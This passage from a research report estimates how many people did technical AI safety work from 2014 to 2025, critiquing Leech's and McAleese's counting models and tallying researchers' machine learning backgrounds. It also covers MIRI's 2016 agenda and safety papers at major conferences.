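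Leech tried a version of this approach in 2020. He started with the number of people in effective altruism and multiplied it by the fraction interested in AI risk, the fraction of those doing direct work, and the share of their time spent on it. Errors in the fractions also multiply, so if each is one and a half times too large, the result is about 3.4 times too large.

He also collected four overlapping lists, which are more useful because each consists of actual people:

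| List | People | Use for a core count |
|---|---|---|
| People who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018 | 94, of whom 37 were full-time | A rough minimum |
| Researchers in a review of work published in 2019 | About 110 | A rough check |
| 80,000 Hours' Google group on AI safety | 400, almost all junior | None |
| AI Watch | 778 | Names to look up |

The Alignment Forum is a website for technical discussion of how to align advanced AI. Leech knew of 37 people there who worked full-time, the same number SoerenMind gave for researchers outside MIRI. The two figures don't confirm each other, because Leech's could include MIRI's staff and left out anyone who had never posted. Engineers and company researchers often had no reason to post. His list also ran until the middle of 2020, so a few of the 37 may have started that year. Still, 37 is a reasonable minimum for the end of 2019.

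A writer who uses the name Larks publishes the review every year. Leech found about 110 AI researchers in the 2019 edition, most of whom he would have described as part of effective altruism or close to it. Together they had produced about 50 papers or pieces of similar size, not counting MIRI's unpublished research. In the three company papers whose authors appear in the section on DeepMind and OpenAI, between half and three quarters of the distinct authors worked mainly on safety. If the same shares held for the 110 researchers, 55 to 83 of them would have worked mainly on safety.

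That calculation has errors in both directions. A review of the whole field includes more academics who mainly work on other topics than three papers from safety teams do, so the right share may be below half. The calculation also misses researchers who published nothing that year, including most of the engineers and several of MIRI's 17 to 19 researchers. The result is too uncertain to narrow the range from the staff lists, but a true number for 2019 as low as 30 or as high as 150 would be surprising.

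Leech's own headcount of organisations is less helpful. His figures for FHI, MIRI and CHAI total 115, while the staff lists give 27 to 41 core researchers for the same three groups at the end of 2019. He thought strategy and policy staff made up about half the field, but halving 115 leaves 57 or 58, which is still more than the staff lists show.

### Leech's model of academic work

Leech made these counts to compare the field with the rest of academia. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, he argued that many academics did work that would help make advanced AI safe, even though they weren't trying to. One of his examples was robustness. A system that breaks when its input contains a little noise is both less capable and less safe, so fixing it improves both. Another example was transparency, or being able to see what a trained system is doing, which was part of 6 of the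 11 proposals for aligning advanced AI that Evan Hubinger had recently summarised.

Leech's model starts with an estimate that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. He then estimated what share of their work was relevant to the long-term problem. He reduced the result by 80% because he assumed that an hour of such work does only a fifth as much good as an hour aimed directly at the problem.

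The relevant share, SR, depends on four quantities:

- C, the share of academic AI work that makes systems more capable;
- S, the share that makes present systems safer;
- CS, the fraction of capabilities work that also helps with present safety;
- SL, the fraction of present safety work that also helps with long-term safety.

The formula is SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL). It discounts capabilities research (C) twice, by CS and SL, and research on present safety (S) once, by SL. Leech said that none of the four values was obvious. The next table uses invented values, with 90,000 academics, to show how the formula works.

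| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| S | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| CS | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| SL | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| Relevant share (SR) | 0.058% | 0.65% | 2.2% |
| Full-time equivalents | 52 | 585 | 1,980 |
| After the 80% discount | 10 | 117 | 396 |

None of these values is absurd, yet the last row varies by a factor of nearly 40. Leech warned readers not to trust his model's average output for a similar reason. His general claim is easier to defend than any particular estimate because there are so many academics. With the 80% discount, academics would match 50 dedicated researchers if about 0.28% of their work was relevant.

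Leech also left out several things that would have raised the total. He didn't count companies' research, which produced about a tenth as many papers as academic research, or any academic field outside computer science. Hilton added an estimate for other fields when he adapted the model. About a third of the self-identified field's work took place at universities such as Oxford and Berkeley, and Leech kept that out of the academic total to avoid counting it twice. He ignored academia's advantages, such as having more senior people who can train juniors.

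Most of the replies were about the discount. A commenter called Buck, presumably MIRI's Buck Shlegeris, gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right about the relative contributions. He thought alignment probably needed people's full attention, and that researchers with other aims would rarely help with the core problems. He estimated that the dedicated field did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. With 50 dedicated researchers and the middle column of the table, that implies a discount of about 96% instead of 80%. Another commenter, Vojta, was so unsure how much a researcher's motives mattered that he could imagine a loss of usefulness anywhere from 10% to 98%. At 98%, academics would need 2.8% of their work to be relevant to match the 50 dedicated researchers, ten times the share needed under Leech's 80% discount.

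Leech had tried to check his model by listing important academic contributions, and found nine from about two decades. They included inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what someone wants from how they behave. Buck replied that Leech had himself named two more important results from the dedicated field in 2019 alone, which didn't suggest that academia was contributing as much. Leech answered that the nine were only the ones he had happened to come across. That is a fair answer, but a list that wasn't compiled systematically can't support his model either.

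Commenters also objected to adding the two kinds of work together. One argued that most mainstream research either helped capabilities more than safety or was neutral between them, so its side benefits for safety might not be a net gain. Another suggested that the discount should increase as AI research grows and spreads into subjects further from alignment. A third, who was helping to introduce AI systems in hospital radiology, thought Leech had missed a great deal of work in companies, where unreliable systems cost money, but also believed that more than 90% of research on explaining AI decisions had very little value for understanding how the models work. If both points are right, there is more adjacent work than Leech counted, but a smaller share of it is relevant.

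Todd replied that the same correction applies to most problems, so it makes AI safety look less neglected only relative to problems that get less help from neighbouring fields. Leech accepted this but thought the absolute amount still mattered, because people planning safety research need to know whether thousands of academics are about to join them. He later wrote of his own post that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". That seems fair, at least if the argument is only that the academic contribution was well above zero.

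Even a perfect version of the model would not improve the core count, because it measures effort rather than people. The 585 full-time equivalents in the middle column could be 585 academics who do nothing else, or 90,000 who each spend about a quarter of an hour a week on something relevant. In the first case, the core count would still exclude anyone who wasn't trying to reduce the risk from advanced AI, and in the second, nobody would have technical AI safety as their main work. The wide count includes academics in adjacent fields, but the model can't show whether there are hundreds of them or tens of thousands, so a usable wide count has to be limited to academics whom somebody can name.

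The Stanford Center for AI Safety, for which no dated staff list turned up, is one such case. Leech used it as his example of the overlap because it worked on many of the relevant topics without mentioning AGI or alignment. On that description, its researchers belong in the wide count at most, so the missing list does not affect the core count. By contrast, the academics who received FLI's grants in 2015 were funded specifically for AI safety. A commenter suggested them to Leech as further examples of adjacent researchers, but those who worked on AI safety full-time are already in the academic row of the staff-list table, so adding them here would count them twice.

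## Growth curves drawn in 2022 and 2025

Stephen McAleese drew two growth curves, one in 2022 and one in 2025, that each give a figure for every year from 2014 to 2019. The 2025 curve is two to four times as high as the 2022 curve in most of those years. He plotted the yearly values on graphs, and the figures below come from applying his rules to his published tables of organisations.

| Technical researchers (FTE) | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
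|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 model | 19 | 22 | 25 | 39 | 54 | 80 |
| 2025 model | 56 | 56 | 108 | 110 | 134 | 134 |

Both series take each organisation's founding year and recent size and fill in the years between with a simple rule, without using staff records from those years. The 2022 rule is crude but gives believable totals from about 2016 onwards. The 2025 rule gives totals that are far too high for the early years, as McAleese has since acknowledged for 2015.

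### The 2022 model

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese assumed that each organisation grew linearly from zero researchers in its founding year to its 2022 size. He therefore estimated that an organisation founded in year f, with S researchers in 2022, had S × (t − f) / (2022 − f) researchers in year t.

His table lists DeepMind with 20 researchers and a founding year of 2012 (it was really 2010), so it gains two a year and has 4 in 2014. MIRI, with 15 researchers and a founding year of 2000, has 9.5 in 2014, and FHI has 5.3. The table has no other organisations for that year, so the total is 18.8.

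The curve gets steeper after 2016 because four groups have that founding year: CHAI, OpenAI, and the research groups of the computer scientists Jacob Steinhardt and David Krueger. Together they had 65 people in 2022, so they add almost 11 a year. In 2019 the total also gains 12.5 people from a row called "Alignment Forum". This row represents 50 people who posted on that site, and its founding year is 2018, when the site opened. The model includes no independent researchers before 2018, although some existed.

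The straight line works worst for organisations that existed long before they had many technical safety researchers. For 2014, it gives MIRI three times the 3 researchers it had, and gives DeepMind 4 when there is no sign of any. By 2019 the line is too low for MIRI, at 13 researchers when there were 17 to 19. It is much more accurate for the organisations that started in 2016. Its 2018 figures of 10 people at CHAI and about 7 at OpenAI are both within the ranges from staff evidence. Some of this agreement is luck, since McAleese later decided that his 2022 figure for CHAI was too high.

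McAleese changed several other sizes after readers commented, but only in the post's main table, which now adds up to 277. The table used for the growth curve still adds up to 237. Using the newer sizes means cutting MIRI from 15 to 10 and CHAI from 30 to 25, adding the AI company GoodAI with 10, and replacing the 50 forum members with 80 "other" researchers whom he had checked one by one. The series then becomes 16, 20, 24, 39, 53 and 87, so the corrections hardly change the figures before 2019.

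His uncertainty about the sizes matters more. The main table has a low and a high figure for each organisation, such as 5 and 60 for DeepMind. Drawing the same straight lines to those figures gives 7 to 41 people for 2014 and 24 to 181 for 2019. These ranges are too wide to be confidence intervals, because reaching either end would require every estimate to be wrong in the same direction. They also don't account for the possibility that growth was not linear.

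### The 2025 model

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) uses a longer list of organisations and a simpler rule. It counts each organisation at its present size in every year from its founding until now, or until it closed. The model therefore never shows an organisation growing after its first year.

For 2014, the table lists 30 people at DeepMind, 10 each at MIRI and FHI, 5 at GoodAI, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for a total of 56. The DeepMind figure is an estimate of its technical safety staff in 2025. The model also uses it for 2010, the year the company started and six years before anyone there can be identified as a full-time safety researcher. Without DeepMind, the 2014 total is 26, which still includes 10 people at FHI, although FHI had one or two technical safety researchers at the time.

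The total then jumps by 52 in 2016, because five groups have that founding year.

| Group | 2025 model, 2016 | Who was there at the end of 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | 1 or 2 safety researchers |
| David Krueger's group | 15 | Krueger, then a student |
| CHAI | 10 | 1 to 4 core researchers |
| Jacob Steinhardt's group | 9 | Steinhardt, then a student |
| Truthful AI | 3 | Owain Evans, then at FHI |

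Krueger and Steinhardt had no research groups in 2016. Krueger was still a student in 2018, though the table lists his group under Cambridge. Evans's group, Truthful AI, did not exist yet, and he is already counted in FHI's row because he worked there. So 27 of the 52 people belong to groups founded later. If the two students count as full-time safety researchers, which is generous, the five rows should add between 4 and 8 people.

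In a footnote to the 2022 post, McAleese called the founding years for Steinhardt's and Krueger's groups "rough guesses" and said the model was fairly robust to them. That was true of the 2022 model, where moving both groups to 2020 or later would lower the 2019 figure from 80 to 73 and leave 2016 unchanged. In the 2025 model, the same correction removes 24 people from each year from 2016 to 2019.

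The smaller rise in 2018 has a similar weakness. Of the 24 people added that year, 20 are at the Stanford Center for AI Safety, whose researchers belong at most in the wide count. The other four are in Scott Niekum's university research group.

After a reader noticed that the 2025 post listed Apart Research twice, McAleese removed one of the rows. The rows now add up to 629 FTEs, including 25 at organisations that have closed, but the table's total still shows 645. Apart Research was founded in 2022, so the correction doesn't affect the figures for 2014 to 2019.

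### Why the second series is so much higher

One reader asked why McAleese's new estimate for 2016 was more than 100 technical researchers when his earlier estimate was fewer than 50. The reader suspected that McAleese kept discovering people who had already been in the field for years. If so, there would be more left to find, and the count for 2025 would be too low by 50% to 100%.

McAleese suggested that the longer list of organisations and the different rule might explain the change. Applying each rule to each table shows how much each factor matters.

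| Table and rule | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 table, straight line | 19 | 22 | 25 | 39 | 54 | 80 |
| 2025 table, straight line | 19 | 22 | 26 | 35 | 44 | 57 |
| 2022 table, constant size | 45 | 45 | 110 | 110 | 160 | 160 |
| 2025 table, constant size | 56 | 56 | 108 | 110 | 134 | 134 |

(In the second row, the lines for MIRI and FHI end in 2024, when the table has their technical work ending.)

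Almost all of the difference comes from the rule. With straight lines, the two tables agree to within one person until 2016. After that, the newer table's figures are lower, mainly because it has fewer people at CHAI and no row for forum members. So the upward revision is not evidence that McAleese had overlooked many researchers from the early years. The 2025 count may well be too low, but showing that would require other evidence.

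The constant-size rule also fails for 2022, when McAleese counted researchers directly. Applied to the 2025 table, it gives 386 technical researchers, compared with his count of 277. Some of the extra 109 could be people he missed at the time. But the table has 40 people at Anthropic and 30 at Apart Research in 2022, compared with his estimates of 15 and 4.

### "At most 30 people"

A reader whom McAleese addresses as Daniel raised the most useful objection. He remembered the field in 2015 and would have guessed that at most 30 people were then doing what he considered research on existential risk from AI. He asked whom McAleese was counting.

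Daniel was guessing from memory ten years later, but his upper limit of 30 is well below the model's 56. His description doesn't exclude people who worked on strategy, so his limit for technical researchers alone would presumably have been lower.

McAleese agreed that his 2015 estimate of about 50 was too high. He explained that the model keeps each organisation at a constant size from the start, and gave DeepMind as an example. He suggested that starting each organisation at one FTE and letting it grow steadily might be more realistic, although that would be wrong for any organisation that grew quickly and then stopped.

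That is very nearly his 2022 model. Starting each organisation at one instead of zero adds about five people in 2016 and fewer in the other years. For 2015 it gives 24, which fits Daniel's limit. But the total is more believable than its parts, which include 7 people at DeepMind and 6 at FHI, several more than either is known to have had.

McAleese concedes this only for 2015, but the same reasoning applies to later years. The problem is worse in 2016, when the model adds OpenAI and CHAI at their full 2025 sizes, along with the three groups that did not exist.

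Both models also undercount in one respect, because a list of organisations made in 2022 or 2025 tends to leave out those that had closed, merged or moved on to something else. Neither table has a row for Google Brain, Ought or the academics who received FLI's grants in 2015. The 2025 table has a column for closures but lists only three, all from 2024. The tables probably miss several people a year, and possibly more than ten in 2016, depending on how many of the grant-holders worked on AI safety full-time. That is too few to offset the overcount in the 2025 series, but it could matter for the 2022 one.

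### What the growth rates can tell us

McAleese fitted an exponential curve, which rises by the same percentage every year, to each set of points. The 2022 curve rises by 28% a year and the 2025 curve by 21%. These rates summarise the assumptions in the models rather than measured growth in the field.

In the 2025 model, all growth comes from new organisations, so the model leaves out the hiring that took MIRI from 3 researchers to at least 17. The total grows by an average of 19% a year over the five years from 2015 to 2019, but unevenly. It rises by 93% in 2016, 2% in 2017 and 22% in 2018, and stays the same in 2015 and 2019.

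Overestimating the size of the early field also makes its growth look too slow. Growth from 56 people in 2014 to the 604 McAleese counted at active organisations in 2025 averages 24% a year, compared with 37% if the field started at 19. McAleese describes his graph as showing relatively slow growth from 2010 to 2020 and rapid growth afterwards. Growth probably did speed up after 2020, but the first decade looks slow partly because his model already has 50 people in 2010.

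The 28% is an average for 2000 to 2022, and for most of that time the model includes only MIRI, FHI and DeepMind. Between 2014 and 2019 the model's points rise faster, by 34% a year. The fitted curve is also above those points. According to the 2025 post, it reaches 484 people in 2025. Working backwards from there at 28% a year gives about 110 for 2019 and 32 for 2014, compared with the model's 80 and 19.

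McAleese compared the forecast of 484 with his new count of 604 and put the error at about 20%. That is respectable for a forecast three years ahead, but it is weak evidence about the years before 2022, because many different histories could have led to the same number of people in 2022 and the same growth afterwards.

A better test is to compare the models with the two counts made at the time, which suggest that the field grew by roughly 37% to 60% a year from the end of 2016 to September 2018. From 2016 to 2018, the field grows by 45% a year in the 2022 model and by 11% in the 2025 model. The 2022 model falls within that range mostly because it starts CHAI and OpenAI at zero in 2016, which is close to what happened.

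So neither percentage is reliable for working backwards from a recent headcount. Starting from 604 people in 2025, growth of 21% a year gives 74 in 2014, and growth of 28% gives 40. Both are far more than the handful who can be identified.

### The size of the field now

The most recent published count found for this report is from September 2025. McAleese estimated that there were about 600 FTEs in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, or 1,100 altogether. He found organisations with Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then checked their websites, LinkedIn and their publications. He described the final numbers as intuitive guesses.

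Some readers thought that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* underestimated the staff of some organisations. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a CHAI researcher called Ben estimated that CHAI had 18 technical FTEs, not 10. On LessWrong, a reader thought that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. Using both readers' figures would add only about 18 people to the total.

If Ben's other objection is right, the count could be much higher. He argued that McAleese had in effect counted people at AI safety organisations, and so had missed researchers, especially academics, who work on the subject without using the label. He also thought that many Chinese groups were missing. McAleese agreed with the first point and said he might add a category for such people. In an earlier reply to the forum question *What happened to the 'only 400 people work in AI safety/governance' number*,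 he had written that the number in academia had probably grown faster than the number at new organisations linked to effective altruism.

The missing category also makes the 604 hard to compare with the 277 he counted in 2022, because 80 of the 277 were "other" researchers with no organisation in the table. The 2025 list has rows for only two or three individuals, though it includes training programmes such as MATS, whose participants were among the 80.

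Later figures from 80,000 Hours don't settle the question. *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people researching AI alignment and control at around 1,000, but its footnote cites McAleese's total of 1,100 people, nearly half of whom do non-technical work. *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI, which is a much wider subject. Todd's figure of thousands covers misalignment alone, but he hasn't published a breakdown.

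For technical research, 600 is therefore best read as a low estimate for September 2025. If the field kept growing by 21% to 28% a year, the same organisations and newer ones like them would have had about 730 to 770 technical FTEs by September 2026. The true number is probably higher, since this projection also leaves out any academics and Chinese groups missing from the 600.

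## How many had machine learning training

As far as their biographies show, none of the 5 technical safety researchers known by name at the end of 2014 had done machine learning research. By the end of 2016, between 8 and 14 of 21 had, and by late 2018, between 17 and 28 of 38 had. The ranges are wide because biographies often leave out what someone studied and people disagree about what counts as training.

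Nobody seems to have published a count of researchers' backgrounds for these years. SoerenMind came closest, noting that most of the researchers in the September 2018 count were at least at PhD level, but didn't say in which subjects. Another answer to the same forum question, *How much funding and researchers were in AI and AI safety*, cites reports from December 2017 that DeepMind had about 700 people, about 400 of them with a PhD. Those reports don't give the subjects either, and they cover the whole company. The shares here therefore come from hiring announcements, team pages and interviews.

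### Two tests and four hard cases

To pass the strict test, a person must have or be working towards a PhD in machine learning. Any PhD with a thesis on machine learning counts, because students also write such theses in computer science, statistics and engineering departments. People can also pass the loose test if they have held a machine learning research job or published a paper at one of three main conferences: NeurIPS (NIPS until 2018), ICML and ICLR. Papers written while working on a safety team count, but the safety job itself doesn't, since everyone on the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI would then pass automatically.

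An organisation announcing a new AI researcher would almost certainly mention a doctorate in machine learning, so someone whose biography describes only other training fails the strict test. People with no biography, or an ambiguous one, count as unclear.

| Researcher | Background | Strict test | Loose test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Physics PhD, then research at Baidu and Google | Fail | Pass |
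| Jan Leike | PhD research on the theory of reinforcement learning, then DeepMind | Pass | Pass |
| Paul Christiano | Mathematics and learning theory, then OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear in 2016, pass in 2018 |
| Andrew Critch | Mathematics PhD on machine learning models, then MIRI | Unclear | Unclear |

The strict test measures the wrong thing, because it treats Amodei, OpenAI's head of safety research, as untrained. He told Wiblin that his physics research was about the brain, and that he switched to AI when building parts of an intelligence began to look like a better way to understand it. At Baidu he helped lead work on Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system. He also said that some people start a PhD, leave after a year or two for an internship at a company and then get a job there. They all fail the strict test too, as does Chris Olah, who never went to college.

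Leike is hard to classify for the opposite reason. His research as a student was about machine learning but was mostly mathematics. His prize-winning paper, which the Future of Humanity Institute lists in its review of 2016, is about Thompson sampling, a method in which an agent picks one of its hypotheses about the world at random, favouring the likelier ones, and acts for a while as if it were true. The paper proves that this works about as well as possible in the long run, under very general conditions. Leike counts as having machine learning training because this work is on reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, which is a main branch of machine learning.

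Christiano might pass too, by the same reasoning. Wiblin describes him as an outstanding mathematics student who did research in learning theory, the mathematical study of how well algorithms can learn from data, and wrote about AI safety independently before OpenAI offered him a job. But he may not have written a thesis on learning theory. He clearly passes the loose test by late 2018, because his paper with Leike and Amodei on learning from human preferences appeared at NIPS in 2017. At the end of 2016 he had been at OpenAI for a few months at most. He and others got part of their training on the job, so whether a person counts can depend on the date.

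Critch is the hardest of the four to classify. According to MIRI's *Final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015), his mathematics PhD at Berkeley applied algebraic geometry to machine learning models, and he had also worked as an algorithmic stock trader. His work differs only slightly from Leike's, which proved results about how an agent learns rather than about the models themselves, so Critch counts as unclear instead of failing. His colleague Scott Garrabrant clearly fails both tests, since his doctoral research was in enumerative combinatorics, the mathematics of counting arrangements.

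The result also depends on which conferences are on the list. MIRI called the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) a top AI conference. Jessica Taylor, Benya Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, who all fail the loose test, had two papers there between them in 2016, both theoretical. Adding UAI to the list would raise the result for the end of 2016 from 8–14 to 11–17 out of 21.

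### The shares at three dates

The next table covers everyone named in the low or high core counts, so the number of people in it is not a new staff total. "Universities" means FHI and CHAI.

| Date and group | People named | Strict: pass | Strict: unclear | Loose: pass | Loose: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **End of 2014** | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MIRI | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Universities | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
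| **End of 2016** | 21 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| MIRI | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Universities | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Companies | 8 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| **Late 2018** | 38 | 5 | 18 | 17 | 11 |
| MIRI | 14 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Universities | 9 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Companies | 15 | 2 | 10 | 11 | 3 |

Leaving out the doubtful members of the core count makes little difference. At the end of 2016, 5 to 9 of the remaining 14 people pass the loose test, or 36% to 64%, compared with 38% to 67% in the table.

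The five people in 2014 were Eliezer Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Nate Soares at MIRI, and Armstrong and Eric Drexler at FHI. Yudkowsky worked on decision theory and mathematical logic. Fallenstein had a bachelor's degree in mathematics, according to The Org's *Benya Fallenstein*, and Soares had been a software engineer at Google. Armstrong is a mathematician, and Drexler is best known for his work on nanotechnology. The count excludes Owain Evans because MIT Probabilistic Computing Project's *Former Members* dates his move to Oxford to 2015.

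MIRI did not look for machine learning experience when it hired Fallenstein and Soares in March 2014. Its announcement, which the LessWrong post *One medical expansion of MIRI* reproduces, says that Fallenstein had attended four MIRI workshops and helped produce several new results, and that Soares had worked through much of MIRI's course list before a December 2013 workshop, where he impressed people. The zero for 2014 may still be slightly too low, because it leaves out Christiano, who was not yet at an organisation in the table, and any students working with Stuart Russell.

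At the end of 2016, MIRI had people who knew some machine learning, but nobody who clearly passes either test. Taylor had studied it for a master's degree at Stanford. She fails both tests because they require research experience, and a master's course usually provides little. Patrick LaVictoire had a mathematics PhD and had done applied machine learning and data science at Quixey. MIRI (2016) reported that Ryan Carey had been a data scientist. Jobs like these range from research to running standard software, so it is unclear whether either man passes the loose test.

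Most of the people MIRI hired over the next two years were mathematicians or programmers. Only Sam Eisenstat clearly had machine learning training, having worked at Google on building deep learning models automatically. MIRI (2017) announced him together with Marcello Herreshoff, who had picked up a background in machine learning during five years as a software engineer at Google. Herreshoff is an unclear case, as is Abram Demski, who was finishing a PhD in computer science. Buck Shlegeris and Ben Weinstein-Raun had been software engineers, at PayPal and the self-driving car company Cruise respectively, and MIRI introduced Edward Kmett as a developer in the programming language Haskell. No useful biography turned up for Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Jesse Liptrap or Nick Tarleton. Even if all six unclear cases are counted as trained, only half of MIRI's researchers had machine learning training.

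The university groups were more mixed. Evans did his PhD in philosophy, but in an MIT group that builds software for reasoning with probabilities. At FHI he led work on two reinforcement learning papers for workshops at NIPS in 2016. He passes only the loose test. Russell has a Stanford doctorate in computer science, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* lists machine learning among his many research interests, so he passes the loose test, but it is unclear whether he passes the strict one. The three named CHAI students, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Daniel Filan and Rohin Shah, count as strict passes in 2018 on the assumption that their theses reflected the centre's research, much of which was about learning what people want.

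The table probably understates the share at universities, because it lists at most half of CHAI's researchers in 2018 and most of the others were presumably PhD students. It also leaves out people like David Krueger, whom Wiblin described as a machine learning PhD student. Krueger would pass the strict test, but it isn't clear that safety was already his main work.

The strict test is almost useless for the companies. Only Leike and Victoria Krakovna, whose Harvard thesis moved towards machine learning, clearly pass at either date, and it is unclear whether ten of the 15 people there in 2018 pass. Future of Life Institute's *BAGI bios* (2019), which has biographies of people at a conference that January, might resolve a few of these cases.

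The loose test gives a much clearer answer, with 5 of 8 people passing in 2016 and 11 of 15 in 2018. But the 2018 figure is biased upward, because several DeepMind researchers are known only from papers, and a paper at a main conference is one way to pass. Author lists tend to miss engineers such as Daniel Ziegler, who fails both tests. Four more engineers like him would change the 2018 result to 11–14 out of 19, still more than half.

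If half of the unclear cases pass the loose test, the overall share was about 52% at the end of 2016 and 59% in late 2018, an increase too small to trust. The evidence for a change since 2014 is much stronger, and that change came almost entirely from outside MIRI. Without MIRI, 8 to 11 of 13 people pass in 2016 and 16 to 21 of 24 in 2018. Any single percentage for the whole field therefore depends mostly on how large MIRI is assumed to have been relative to everyone else.

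### MIRI's machine learning agenda

The count for MIRI would be different if it covered people who worked on machine learning instead of people trained in it. In a May 2016 post by Taylor, MIRI (2016) announced a research programme on "value alignment for advanced machine learning systems". Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch, half of the research team, planned to spend most of their time on it for at least a year, but none of them clearly passes either test for machine learning training.

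The programme began with the question of what would happen if methods like those of current machine learning led to AGI. It listed eight problems, including these:

- Ambiguity: suppose every photograph of a tank in the training data shows a cloudy day, and every photograph without a tank shows a sunny one. A system should notice that it can't classify a tank on a sunny day, and ask.
- Side effects: a system told to build a house for a homeless family should know not to demolish the neighbours' houses for materials.
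- Mild optimisation: people should be able to tell a system not to try too hard, in case a large effort has large effects that nobody intended.

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) grouped eight research areas around two obstacles: giving a system the right objective, and preventing harmful behaviour when the objective is slightly wrong. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) connected this agenda to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

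A researcher could study the tank problem by training image classifiers and testing them on unusual photographs. MIRI was more interested in mathematical limits on how often such a system would make mistakes or need to ask for help, and said much of the work would aim to improve theoretical understanding. Carey, who joined in September to support Taylor, did some practical work, setting up tools in TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks, for a project with LaVictoire. The programme's staff included a mathematician who was preparing experiments and a computer scientist who did mostly theory.

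MIRI's focus on the agenda didn't last long. MIRI had predicted modest progress in 2016 on the two areas the agenda emphasised, and rated actual progress as limited in one and weak to modest in the other. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that Taylor and LaVictoire had left, which confirms two of the three departures assumed in the staff count for that year. MIRI later said it had reduced its focus on the agenda because the problems had proved less obviously tractable than its other research.

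In the same year, just as the people on its machine learning agenda were leaving, MIRI began other projects that relied much more on programming and experiments. It also ran a summer trial in which software engineers trained to become research engineers, and hired one of them. Eisenstat, by contrast, moved from deep learning at Google to work on the foundations of reasoning at MIRI.

In the summer of 2016, three of MIRI's six researchers were working on machine learning projects, rising to four of seven once Carey arrived. None of the seven clearly had training in machine learning. Researchers can reasonably be counted by project or by training, but estimating how many could have run a large experiment at DeepMind requires the count by training.

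MIRI's low share was largely its own choice. It wrote that its newer research could grow with the number of good mathematicians and engineers it employed, and didn't mention machine learning researchers. By contrast, Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI did not lower its machine learning standards for people who wanted to work on safety, and that strong machine learning talent was the limiting factor. He got "pretty nervous" about safety researchers without that background, even if their work didn't use it. He thought someone who believes a machine learning system can't be made safe should know enough to explain why.

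### Safety papers at the main conferences

A 2026 classification of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 onwards (excluding NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place) offers an outside check. A language model read each title and abstract and chose one of four categories: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classified 9 of the 2,701 papers accepted in 2019, or 0.3%, as AI safety.

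The safety category is wider than the core count in some ways, since it includes work on adversarial examples by people with no particular interest in catastrophic risk. It may be narrower in other ways. A paper on explaining a neural network's decisions could go into either of the first two categories, depending on the wording of its abstract.

Most safety research never reached these conferences, so nine papers a year doesn't mean that only a handful of people were doing it. Even if all nine were among the roughly 50 pieces in Larks's review of 2019, more than 80% of those pieces appeared elsewhere. The classification leaves out workshop papers, including Evans's two from 2016, as well as many preprints and forum posts. The conferences also accepted only 20% to 30% of all submissions. If they accepted safety papers at about the same rate, nine accepted papers means 30 to 45 submitted ones.

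Most papers also have several authors. The three company papers on learning from human preferences and reward modeling had 12 different authors, so nine papers at the same rate would have 36. If half to three quarters of them worked mainly on safety, as with the company papers, that gives 18 to 27 people. This is very close to the 17 to 28 who pass the loose test in late 2018, though the match is partly luck. Only five of the nine papers had an identifiable link to a safety organisation or funder, and the same calculation for those five gives 10 to 15 people.
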